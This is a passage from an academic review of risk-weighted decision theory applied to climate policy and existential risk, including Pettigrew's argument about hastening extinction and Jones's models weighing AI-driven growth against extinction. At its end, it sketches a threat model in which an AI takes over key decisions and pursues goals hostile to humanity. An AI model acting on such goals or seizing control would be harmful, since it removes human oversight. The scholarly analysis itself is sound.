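|---|---|---|
| Chance of 6 degrees of warming | 5% | 1% |
| Utility if it happens | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Utility if it does not | 500 | 0 |
| Expected utility | −25 | −100 |
| REU with r(p) = p^2.5 | −764 | −248 |

Expected utility favours unrestricted emissions, while REU favours limiting them. The example is finely balanced, so even mild caution, represented by an exponent just above about 1.2, reverses the expected-utility result. The choice still depends on how much people give up by taking precautions. A risk-neutral future person prefers the industrious policy if its benefit without severe warming exceeds 421, while a person with r(p) = p^2.5 prefers it only if that benefit exceeds about 1,086.

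People alive today would lose much less from the warming, with a utility of −1,000, and they prefer the industrious policy. Buchak argues that future people's preferences must count for at least as much, because future people are at least as numerous and have more at stake. Her numbers support this conclusion less than she implies. Present people gain 435 in expected utility from the industrious policy, and future people gain 516 in REU from the precautionary one. If the two groups are equally large and one simply adds these figures, the precautionary policy is slightly better. If r(p) = p² for future people, they gain only 325 from it, and the industrious policy is better. The case for precaution is much stronger if future people greatly outnumber present ones.

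### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Buchak offers her approach as a replacement for the strong precautionary principle, under which we should take precautions against serious environmental harm whenever we cannot rule it out. Critics, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, object that the principle is vague about which harms count and ignores the risks and costs of the precautions. Sunstein also thinks it reflects a habit of focusing on the size of a harm and neglecting its probability. REU avoids most of these problems because every outcome and every probability affects the result.

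Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is the extreme case of REU in which r(p) = 0 for every p below 1, and Buchak considers it unreasonable because it gives weight only to the worst case. If the safe path carried no risk of extinction, maximin would rule out the technology even at a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction. It would rank the two options equally if the safe path carried any risk, since both could then end in extinction. It also ranks Buchak's two climate policies equally, because the worst outcome is −10,000 under both, although it is five times as likely under one of them.

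Defenders of maximin usually confine it to cases in which nobody can assign probabilities and the differences between the better outcomes hardly matter. Buchak replies that in climate policy those differences are large.

Sunstein has defended a precautionary principle for catastrophic harm. Under its modest form, regulators should give unlikely catastrophes their full expected value, which people and governments often fail to do. He would go further, towards maximin, only when the probabilities are unknown and the precautions are not themselves too costly or dangerous. On this view, a society might need maximin if it had no idea of its extinction risk, but would not need it if it knew the risk was 10%.

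In a 2014 paper, Nassim Taleb and several co-authors reserve the precautionary principle for ruin, meaning irreversible harm that can spread across the whole system, and leave local harm to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They therefore apply the principle to genetically modified crops but mostly not to nuclear power. Their main argument is the familiar one that a society that keeps taking even a small risk of ruin is certain to be ruined eventually.

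This is a good argument for limiting the total risk a society runs over time, but a weaker one for banning a single gamble, because one dangerous step could reduce later dangers and so raise the chance of long-run survival. Taleb's rule also has the same problem as Kelly's, because every available path carries some risk of ruin.

### Respecting people who may never exist

Buchak argues for caution on the grounds that decision-makers should respect each affected person's attitude to risk. Mogensen argues that this ideal fails when the choice determines who will exist.

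Mogensen starts with a fixed group of two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the Allais preferences. Gamble E gives A to Afryea and D to Beom-seok, while gamble F gives B to Afryea and C to Beom-seok. Both people prefer F. But whichever ticket is drawn, E and F give the same two prizes and differ at most in who gets which. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then applies a risk function to the totals must therefore be indifferent between E and F. Mogensen concludes that a planner who respects people's attitudes has to calculate each person's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) before combining the results.

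That method needs a welfare level for every person in every outcome, and people who exist in only some outcomes don't have one. When extinction is a possible outcome, this is true of all later generations. Climate policy raises the problem too, because different policies lead to different people being born.

Some philosophers would give the non-existent a welfare of zero, which Mogensen finds incredible. Another way out is to calculate each person's REU within each possible population, and then apply the risk function across the populations. Timothy Luke Williamson supplied a counterexample, with three equally likely states and r(p) = p² throughout:

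| State | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba in gamble G | Csaba in gamble H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | never exists | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | never exists | 1 |

In G, each state has a different population, with total welfare of 4, 10 and 10, so the score is 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. In H, states 2 and 3 contain the same three people, so the method merges them and applies the risk function to each person's prospects within the merged state. The resulting values sum to 2.5 + 2.5 + 0.25 = 5.25, and the overall score is 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56. H scores much worse than G, though the only difference is that Csaba has a life worth living in state 3 of H.

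Richard Pettigrew, who has used REU to challenge the case for preventing extinction, replied to an earlier draft that a planner needs to justify to the people affected only the choice of risk function, not each decision. Mogensen answers that this does not defend a planner who picks E when both people want F. E and F tie under every risk function applied to the totals, so the planner's choice does not respond to the two people's attitudes.

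Mogensen's argument does not affect how the Risk Principle applies to people who will exist whatever the society chooses. Their possible objections could still justify a cutoff of 6.7% or lower for the technology. But respect for attitudes that may never exist does not justify extra caution on behalf of later generations, so those who want it need another argument.

### Whether caution disappears over many decisions

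Society takes many risks, and a cautious planner may reject one risk alone but accept several together. Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, considers an even gamble between losing 1 unit of welfare and gaining 2. With the risk function r(p) = p², the gamble's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, so the planner refuses it. Two such gambles, if independent, have a combined REU of −0.125, but three have a combined REU of +0.094, so the planner should accept all three together.

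Risks that the planner cannot avoid have a similar effect. Stefánsson describes an uncertain future in which total welfare could be anything from −5 to 205, with an average of 100. Adding the single gamble raises this future's REU from 62.03 to 62.27. If the planner were certain that total welfare would be 100, the same gamble would lower the REU to 99.75.

These arguments depend on conditions that dangerous technologies often don't meet. The gambles must be largely independent, because three perfectly correlated ones score −0.75. Society must also be able to stop a policy that goes wrong. Stefánsson's example of a policy that is hard to stop is Sweden's decision in the 1990s to open state-funded schooling to private providers. He reports that most experts now consider it harmful, but the providers have lobbied hard to keep it.

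Most importantly, both arguments require that a loss not prevent the planner from taking the later gambles, so Stefánsson says that neither applies to a risk of extinction. Looking further ahead can even make a planner more cautious about such a risk. A planner who expects only two more favourable gambles might accept an even chance of extinction or a gain of 2 units, whereas one who expects a hundred would refuse. An unavoidable background risk does not make the society bolder either. If both paths carry a separate 10% risk of extinction and r(p) = p², the background risk multiplies both REUs by 0.81, so the cutoff stays at 6.7%.

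Johanna Thoma and others argue that a risk-avoidant person who faces enough decisions, and treats them as a single plan, will choose almost exactly as a risk-neutral person would. They conclude that REU offers no real alternative. Wilkinson proves part of this in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* If r is continuous and one option has a higher expected value than another, then repeating the first option enough times is always better by REU than repeating the second equally often.

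However, the number of repetitions needed can be very large. Wilkinson compares surgery that cures one person of blindness for certain with lobbying that has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. By his formula, someone with r(p) = p² would prefer lobbying only if the choice were repeated roughly 320,000 times. He reports that 11 repetitions are enough, but this looks like a slip. After 11 attempts, the chance that lobbying has cured anyone is only about 10%, so its REU is about 1.1, compared with 11 for surgery. The larger number strengthens his case against the long-run argument.

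Wilkinson also finds several kinds of decision in which the two theories continue to disagree:

- When the options have equal expected values, a risk-avoidant person prefers the safer one however often she repeats the choice.
- For any fixed number of later decisions, a sufficiently risk-avoidant person will still choose differently from a risk-neutral one.
- Even a moderately risk-avoidant person will do so if the stakes are high enough, as they might be for a leader deciding whether to start a war.
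- People who do not commit themselves to a lifelong plan will judge their last few decisions almost in isolation.

The long-run argument is fairly convincing for everyday charity and public spending, but it has little force against extra caution about extinction, because a decision that risks extinction has very high stakes and may be the last one.

### Independence, betweenness and a rival theory

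The Allais choices violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one option to another must keep that preference when the same chance of the same third prize is mixed into both.

Breaking the axiom can make a person abandon her own plans. The person above, with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, chose B over A. If she then learns that her ticket is not among the first 89, A gives her a 10-in-11 chance of $5m, with an REU of 1.65, while B is still worth 1. She now wants to switch, although she knew when she chose B that this might happen. To keep to her plan, she must either follow it against her current preference or bind herself in advance.

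In *Rational risk-aversion*, Williamson and Bottomley (2024) accept that expected utility theory is too strict, but object that REU also violates a weaker axiom, betweenness. Betweenness requires that if you are indifferent between two options, you are also indifferent about letting a coin decide between them. Payró (2025) gives a version for strict preferences, which requires a mixture of two lotteries to rank between them.

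With r(p) = p², a guaranteed utility of 25 has an REU of 25, and so does an even chance of 100 or 0. A coin toss between these two options gives a 25% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 25 and a 25% chance of 100, and its REU is only 18.75. Similarly, at its exact cutoff, the society would value the technology and the safe path at 6 each, but a coin toss between them at 5.80. It is hard to see why the toss would be worse than either option when both would be equally welcome.

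Williamson and Bottomley also object that expected utility and REU make risk matter in the same way for loose change as for millions. They propose an interpretation of weighted-linear utility theory, which attaches a weight w to each outcome according to its value:

WLU = (sum of p × w × u) / (sum of p × w)

Giving worse outcomes larger weights makes a person cautious. The formula is a weighted average, so it satisfies betweenness. The weights can also vary with the stakes, so someone could be nearly neutral about small bets and still give extinction much extra weight.

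If the society with γ = 2 gives extinction twice the weight of success, its cutoff is 0.9/(0.9 + 6 × 2), or about 7.0%. Giving extinction ten times the weight lowers the cutoff to 1.5%. The theory does not specify which weight is right. In this choice, doubling the weight has the same effect as keeping expected utility theory and placing today's life 12 units above extinction instead of 6. The society's decision alone therefore could not show whether it was more averse to risk or thought extinction worse, but its choices among gambles that do not threaten extinction could help distinguish the two.

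## Whether risk aversion favours preventing human extinction

In the society's choice, extinction was the worst possible outcome, so every kind of caution counted against the technology. But caution can favour extinction if humanity might otherwise survive into something worse, such as a permanent tyranny in which most lives contain far more suffering than happiness. Extinction is then the safe option, because it rules out both the worst outcome and the best one.

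Suppose extinction has a value of 0, and survival has a 65% chance of leading to a good future worth +10 and a 35% chance of leading to a miserable one worth −10. The expected value of survival is +3. With the risk function r(p) = p², its risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is −10 + 0.65² × 20 = −1.55, so a planner with that function prefers extinction. She would prefer survival only if the chance of a good future were above about 71%, compared with 50% for a risk-neutral planner. If the worse future were even slightly better than extinction, survival would be better in either case, and no degree of risk aversion would lead her to prefer extinction.

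### Pettigrew's argument

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, turns this possibility into an argument about philanthropy. A donor can do nothing, give to a "Happy Future Fund" that reduces the risk of extinction, or give to a "Quiet End Foundation" that works towards a painless end to humanity. Both charities are imaginary. Pettigrew measures value by total human pleasure minus total human pain, and his unit is one year of life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. He considers four futures:

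| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing | Weight with r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The long happy and long miserable futures each last a billion years, with about ten billion people alive at any time. Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so the two futures have equal and opposite values. He also makes the happy future 100 times as likely as the miserable one, as a concession to longtermists, who expect the past thousand years of rising well-being to continue.

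The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other charity raises it by the same amount. In each case, the probabilities of the other outcomes adjust in proportion. The Happy Future Fund therefore raises expected value by about a billion units. Using the same money to save a hundred young children from a fatal illness, if that were possible, would add only about seven thousand years of ordinary life. A donor who maximises expected value should therefore give to the Happy Future Fund.

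The last column of the table shows why a risk-averse donor disagrees. The happy future gets only about a fifth as much weight as the miserable one, although it is 100 times as likely. The Quiet End Foundation now raises REU by about 9 million units, and the Happy Future Fund lowers it by about the same amount. This degree of caution is not extreme, since someone with this risk function values seeing about 35 new species of bird for certain as much as an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The Quiet End Foundation has the higher REU for any exponent above about 1.41.

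Pettigrew moves from this calculation to a moral conclusion by arguing that consequentialism ranks outcomes but includes no rule for choosing when the outcome is uncertain. One way to supply such a rule is for each person to combine the correct moral values with her own attitude to risk. On that view, a moderately risk-averse longtermist should support the Quiet End Foundation.

Pettigrew also offers an argument that applies to people who are not risk-averse themselves. He imagines a climber leading seven others, all roped together, who must decide without consulting them whether to attempt a dangerous section. Five members of the group would go on and three would turn back, and they differ only in their attitudes to risk. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a choice that could harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them.

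He prefers this to Buchak's Risk Principle, under which a one-in-a-million chance that someone would reject a gamble could be enough to forbid it. But he thinks his weaker principle may still require everyone to favour the Quiet End Foundation, because most people are risk-averse and future people probably will be too.

Pettigrew does not endorse that conclusion. He expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject either the longtermist's account of value or consequentialism itself, and says he does not know which lesson to draw. He hopes to make people think harder about risk rather than change where they donate.

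### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the scale leaves out much of what makes the future valuable. The long happy future would contain art, science and friendship, and their absence from the miserable future may not make it worse by the same amount. Pettigrew accepts that this could reverse the result, but calculates that, with an exponent of 1.5, such goods would have to make the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable. With an exponent of 1.6, even an eightfold increase would not be enough.

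He is less convinced that humanity's existence is valuable in itself. In his view, we value it because of what people can do, and in the miserable future they never do those things. Including animals or artificial minds doesn't help either, since it adds potential suffering as well as potential happiness.

A more serious weakness is that the result is very sensitive to the probability of the miserable future, which nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. With an exponent of 1.5, lowering that probability from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 25 million makes the Happy Future Fund the better choice. With an exponent of 2, the threshold is about 1 in 100 million, and larger exponents barely change it, because the value of the almost certain mediocre future then outweighs the danger of misery. Pettigrew shows that the risk of extinction hardly matters, since the Quiet End Foundation is still the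 better choice whether that risk is 1 in 50 or 1 in 6.

The result also depends on which charities are compared. A donor who fears the miserable future could try to prevent it directly. If she could reduce its probability by as much as the Quiet End Foundation does, without making extinction more likely, every risk function would favour her doing so. Pettigrew also considers a version in which both charities make any surviving civilisation more likely to be a good one. The Happy Future Fund then overtakes the Quiet End Foundation quickly with an exponent of 1.5, but much more slowly with an exponent of 2. So if improving the future is feasible, risk aversion gives a stronger reason to do that than to bring about extinction.

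Others would reject REU as a guide to moral choice, even if it is a reasonable guide to personal ones. One reason is that it can override unanimous preferences. In Pettigrew's example, Ann is risk-neutral and Bob has r(p) = p^1.4. A fair coin decides the outcome:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | +12 or −8 | +1 for certain |
| Bob | 0 for certain | +12 or −8 |
| Total | +12 or −8 | +13 or −7 |

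Ann prefers A because the gamble has an expected value of 2. Bob also prefers A, because the gamble in B has an REU of about −0.42 for him. But B has the higher total whichever way the coin lands, so any sensible rule based only on totals favours B. Pettigrew infers that expected value theory has the same problem. He is right about this case, but it does not support using REU for moral choices.

Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* applies the long-run argument to moral choices, but the argument is weak when extinction is at stake.

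The remaining reply is to reject the total view, on which the value of a future is the sum of the happiness and suffering in it. On a person-affecting view, extinction again ranks near the bottom because people alive today would die, so risk aversion favours preventing it. But some people hold that creating miserable lives is bad and creating happy ones is neutral. Leaving aside the interests of people alive today, they would value survival in the opening example at 0.65 × 0 − 0.35 × 10 = −3.5, and would prefer extinction even without being risk-averse.

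### Aversion to making no difference

A donor can also be cautious about her own contribution. However the world turns out, she may dislike that her money will probably achieve nothing. This attitude can conflict with ordinary risk aversion. Suppose the world will be worth 100 units with probability 90% and 0 with probability 10%. The donor can add 1 unit for certain, or add 10 units only if the world would otherwise be worth 0. Both options add 1 unit on average.

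If she applies r(p) = p² to the state of the world, the second option is better (82.9 to 82) because it improves the worst case. If she applies the same function to the difference she makes, the first is better (1 to 0.1). Work to prevent extinction resembles the second option, since it will probably make no difference but could matter enormously if a catastrophe would otherwise have happened.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report by Laura Duffy for a research organisation that compares charitable causes, models both attitudes:

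- For avoiding the worst outcomes, Duffy applies REU to eight states of the world, which depend on whether an existential catastrophe occurs and whether farmed hens and shrimp are sentient and suffering.
- For difference-making, she applies REU or weighted-linear utility to the change that a donation causes. Existential-risk work counts as a success only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.
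- In another difference-making model, she counts any reduction in the probability of catastrophe as a benefit, but gives extra weight to the most pessimistic estimates of the donation's effect. This is a form of aversion to unknown probabilities.

She compares two kinds of existential-risk project, risky and conservative. The risky kind has a higher expected value but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. For each kind, she assumes that the benefits last either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years.

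The results below are orders of magnitude per $1,000 spent. A score of 3 means a benefit of at least 1,000 units, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Project | Risk-neutral | REU for the world | REU for the world, with strong ambiguity aversion | REU for the difference made | Expected difference, with strong ambiguity aversion |
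|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long-lasting | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 | −5 |
| Conservative, long-lasting | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Risky, shorter-lasting | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Conservative, shorter-lasting | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Cage-free hen campaigns | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reducing ammonia in shrimp farms | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Existential-risk work with long-lasting benefits ranks first for a risk-neutral donor and for one who only wants to avoid the worst states of the world. For a donor moderately averse to making no difference, all four existential-risk projects are worse than doing nothing. Such a donor would need a 5% chance of saving 1,000 people to prefer it to saving 10 for certain. Rethink Priorities finds that even someone who would accept a 3% chance should avoid all four projects.

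If reducing the probability of catastrophe counts as a benefit in itself, the conservative projects have positive value again, but the risky ones do not. Malaria nets have positive value throughout, though hen campaigns are usually at least ten times as valuable. That comparison depends heavily on how much hens can suffer compared with people. Many other inputs are guesses, and the shrimp ammonia project is hypothetical.

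The third column seems to contradict Pettigrew because Duffy's model leaves out long miserable futures. In the model, an existential catastrophe is therefore always among the worst possible outcomes, and REU favours preventing it. Duffy lists future suffering as a possible extension. Adding a future worse than extinction could lower the scores in that column or make them negative.

A donor who cares about other people seems to have little reason to be averse to making no difference. Suppose 100,000 donors each choose between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and an independent 1% chance of saving 1,200. If they all choose the 99% chance, they save about 990,000 people. If they all choose the 1% chance, they will almost certainly save more, and about 1.2 million on average, even though 99% of the donors will achieve nothing. This reasoning is weaker for existential risk, where many donations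 affect the same event and their successes are not independent. Even so, wanting to avoid wasting one's own money is different from wanting to make the world safer.

### When the future has no expected value

All these comparisons assume that the future's expected value exists. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that it may not, even if every possible future has a finite value. He illustrates this with the Pasadena game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives prizes that alternate between gains and losses. The expected value would be the sum of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, but adding the terms in a different order can produce any total, so the game has no expected value.

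Wilkinson thinks that humanity's future may resemble such a game. If civilisation spreads across space, its settlements will eventually be too far apart for a disaster in one to affect the others. Each settlement may die out or found new ones, and the total number of years that all of them survive has a fat tail. The average year may turn out good or bad. He simplifies the resulting distribution to

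p(v) = a / (b + |v|^1.5)

where v is the value of the future and a and b are positive constants. Futures of enormous value are rare, but their probability falls so slowly that the good ones contribute an infinite amount to the average and the bad ones subtract an infinite amount. The average is therefore undefined.

Giving this model any probability above zero makes the overall expected value undefined. Expected value theory then can't be used to compare any two options, including saving a child's life and leaving her to die.

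One response is to use a utility function that flattens out for both very good and very bad futures, which makes an agent volatility-averse about gains and volatility-seeking about losses. Wilkinson suggests a square root, but this looks slightly too weak for his distribution. The product of the square root of v and its probability shrinks only like 1/v, so the sum of these products still diverges. A cube root would work. If the function treats gains and losses symmetrically, the agent favours survival whenever good futures are likelier than equally extreme bad ones.

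If volatility aversion also applies to losses, however, it produces a more extreme form of Pettigrew's problem. A concave utility function that makes the good tail's contribution to expected utility finite leaves the bad tail's contribution infinitely negative. Survival then has an expected utility of minus infinity, so extinction looks better, no matter how unlikely the bad futures are.

Wilkinson prefers to keep risk neutrality and extend the theory. His method removes an equal share of probability from the best and worst ends of the distribution, calculates the average of what remains, and takes the limit of that average as the share shrinks to zero. If the distribution is symmetric around zero, its value is zero, so preventing extinction is neither good nor bad. If good futures are more likely than equally extreme bad ones, any increase in the chance of survival is worth more than any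 finite benefit to people today. If bad futures are more likely, survival is correspondingly worse than extinction.

The method violates the independence axiom. Cutting both ends equally is the only way to value every symmetric gamble at its centre, though it may seem arbitrary. Wilkinson concludes that his model does not require anyone to become risk-sensitive, though he allows that more complicated models might.

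### Background uncertainty and long shots

A weaker rule, stochastic dominance, may be enough to settle many choices. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Under nearly every decision theory, one should choose the dominant option. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) argues that this rule has surprisingly strong implications for people who care about the total value in the world, because they are very uncertain how much value the world contains independently of their choices.

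The planner with r(p) = p² refused Stefánsson's even gamble between losing 1 unit and gaining 2. On its own, the gamble doesn't dominate refusal, because refusing guarantees that she loses nothing. This can change if the rest of the world's value is uncertain and independent of her decision. If that value follows a two-sided exponential distribution, whose tails shrink by a constant proportion for each extra unit, a standard deviation of 3 is enough to make the gamble dominant. The gamble then gives a higher chance of reaching every level of total value, so even this planner should accept it. The result depends on the shape of the tails, and a normal distribution would not produce it however wide it was.

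Long shots need much more background uncertainty to become dominant. With the same kind of distribution, giving up 1 unit for a one-in-a-million chance of 2 million units becomes dominant only when the standard deviation reaches about 1.8 million. Tarsney therefore thinks we should usually maximise expected value, but may decline gambles that depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical rewards.

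Tarsney's main examples come from existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that future civilisation could support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives, which would make even a tiny reduction in existential risk more important than saving a billion people today. Under Tarsney's rule, pursuing such a reduction can be optional. The rule allows a person to be volatility-averse or volatility-seeking about these gambles, but requires near-neutrality about ordinary ones.

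For decisions about extinction, the background can include only value that does not depend on whether humanity survives, such as the happiness or suffering of life elsewhere in the universe. Someone who thinks there is little such life has less reason to be risk-neutral.

### Whether futures are either excellent or nearly worthless

Bostrom also proposed a rule called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the rule depends on an assumption called Dichotomy. This assumption holds that almost all likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless, and that our actions can change only how likely each kind is.

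If futures could have only two levels of value, attitudes to volatility would not matter. The option with the higher chance of the better outcome would dominate, so cautious and adventurous people would both follow Maxipok. Volatility preference matters when some futures fall between those levels or are worse than nothing.

One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually discover what is valuable and pursue it. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a dictator might learn what is valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it. Different groups could also divide the resources of space and use only some of them well.

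Another defence is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. But according to the paper, it is implausible that badness also has a limit, since making a hellish world ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse. If a happy civilisation in our solar system is already close to the upper limit, and there are roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, the worst future could be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. Humanity's survival would then be bad in expectation if the probability that someone fills the reachable universe with suffering were above about 1 in 10^22. Putting a limit on value but not on badness is an extreme form of volatility aversion, and it leads back to Pettigrew's conclusion.

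The last defence is that the best uses of resources are perhaps thousands of times better than ordinary ones, so that any future without them is nearly worthless by comparison. An expected-value maximiser who believed this would accept a lot of volatility, giving up a guaranteed ordinary future for a 1-in-500 chance of one that was 1,000 times better. The paper takes no position on whether the best uses are that much better, but points out that a civilisation could devote anything from none to all of its resources to them, which would produce many intermediate futures.

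The paper's example of a strong world government illustrates the practical disagreement. Creating the government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5%. Maxipok favours creating it. If a free civilisation is worth 100 and extinction 0, creating the government guarantees a value of 95, while refusing has an expected value of 99. With r(p) = p², refusing still has the higher REU, 98 compared with 95, and the exponent would have to exceed about 5.1 to reverse the result. If the risk of extinction were 3%, refusing would have an expected value of 97 but an REU of only 94.1, so a risk-neutral planner would reject the government and a planner with r(p) = p² would accept it.

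## Growth models that weigh faster growth from AI against extinction

The society with the risky technology could only accept or refuse a single gamble. In practice, a society can also decide how long to use a dangerous technology, with each extra year bringing more growth and more risk. Economists have modelled this decision for AI, expressing an attitude to risk as years of use, an acceptable chance of extinction or a share of GDP.

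### How long to run a dangerous technology

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), circulated in 2023 and later published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, contains two such models. In the simpler one, society runs an advanced AI for T years. During that time, consumption per person grows at a rate g of 10% a year, five times the average American rate of the past 150 years, and there is a probability δ each year that everyone dies. If humanity survives, society then switches the AI off and keeps the level of consumption it has reached. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, so nobody has to wait for the gains.

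If today's consumption is 1, expected utility is proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT)

The first factor is the chance of surviving. Running the AI slightly longer raises consumption, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption. It also puts the whole utility of being alive at risk, which costs δ × u(c). Society should stop when the gain equals the cost:

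v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate multiply the gain and the loss by the same factor, so they cancel out.

Today's v is 6, the value of a year of life already used for the society's choice. Jones derives it from the $10 million or so that Americans typically put on preventing one death, spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old has left to live. The figure rises as people get richer, because another dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying:

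- γ = 1: v(c) = 6 + log c
- γ = 2: v(c) = 7c − 1
- γ = 3: v(c) = 6.5c² − 0.5

If the AI kills everyone with probability 1% a year, the ratio of the growth rate to the extinction risk (g/δ) is 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption rises by a factor of | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
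| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the extinction risk δ is 2% a year, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever its γ. The dividing line is a risk of about 1.7% a year. When γ is 1 or more, volatility preference therefore determines when to stop the AI but doesn't affect whether to start it.

The annual risks are invented, which matters most when γ = 1. An annual risk one percentage point higher would move that society from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none, and nobody could measure such a difference in advance. The case for its 40-year programme is also weaker than it looks. The society values the whole programme about as highly as a guaranteed doubling of consumption, and stopping after 20 years would secure 78% of the gain in expected utility with an extinction risk of 18%.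 The results for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are more robust, since society accepts little risk in either case.

Using a single planner with average consumption also leaves out a conflict between rich and poor. Jones points out that poorer people would be more willing to gamble. With γ = 2, someone with half the average consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would start the AI at any risk below 4% a year. Someone with twice the average values it at 13 years of consumption and would refuse any risk above about 0.8% a year.

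### One launch decision, and the value of longer lives

Jones's second model solves for the highest extinction risk worth accepting, instead of relying on an invented annual risk. Society launches the AI once, and either everyone dies immediately or consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. Jones discounts the future at 2% a year, half for individual mortality and half for impatience, after allowing for births.

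For γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. Without AI, total discounted utility is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325. The first term is what people would get if they were infinitely rich from the start, and the second is their shortfall, which is smaller when growth is faster. With AI, the total is 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 342. The cutoff is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. The table gives the cutoffs from Jones, who uses γ = 1.01 to approximate logarithmic utility.

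| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With bounded utility, even infinite consumption again adds little. For γ = 2, the extinction-risk cutoff never exceeds half the 14.3% limit in the tenfold-consumption example, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide half of the discounted benefit anyway.

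Longer lives have a much larger effect. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and for γ = 2 it raises total utility with AI to 458. The cutoff becomes 1 − 325/458, or 29%. Longer life would justify a risk of about 26% even if growth stayed at 2%. The effect is larger because each additional year of life is worth about as much as the one before it, while additional consumption adds less and less as utility approaches its ceiling.

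γ matters far less when the benefit is longer life rather than faster growth. A society with γ = 3 accepts less than half as much risk for faster growth as one with γ = 2, but almost as much risk for longer life. Both societies are averse to spread in consumption and neutral about spread in discounted years of life. Someone who gives extra weight to worse outcomes would be more cautious. With the risk function r(p) = p², the 29% cutoff falls to about 16%.

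The result also depends on Jones's assumption that mortality would never improve without AI. If ordinary medicine achieved the same halving 50 years later, the cutoff for γ = 2 would fall from 29% to about 20%.

Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the cutoff, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. When Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the cutoff for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%. The birth rate is fixed in this model, so lower mortality also makes the population grow faster forever.

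Jones argues that population growth does not drive the result. In his second example, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, and a utilitarian who does not discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%. That is still very high, but far below 91%, so population growth does seem to account for much of the larger figure. People with a person-affecting view could accept the original 29%, because the calculation is the same for one self-interested person who discounts at 1% a year and faces the same death rates. They have no reason to accept 91%, which depends on counting people who do not yet exist.

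A more basic objection is that Jones treats a chance of extinction as equivalent to an equal rise in everybody's chance of dying. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) explain in *The Paradox of Doom* that the two differ for anyone who cares about her descendants, because extinction also kills the children who could have outlived their parents. If the added loss of descendants doubles the difference in utility between success and extinction, the 29% cutoff falls to 14.5%.

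Jones's cutoffs are also based on a comparison between launching now and never launching. He acknowledges that safety research might reduce the risk, which could make waiting better than either. A cutoff of 29% therefore doesn't mean that society should launch at a risk of 20% if a few years' work could halve it. Nick Bostrom examines the option of waiting in a later model.

### When extinction comes later

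Jones's launch decision carries a risk that society either survives at the start or doesn't. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add the possibility that an AI serves people well for decades and then destroys them. They break the overall risk into four probabilities:

- p₁ is the chance that an AI arrives that can do all economically valuable work better than people.
- p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions.
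- p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
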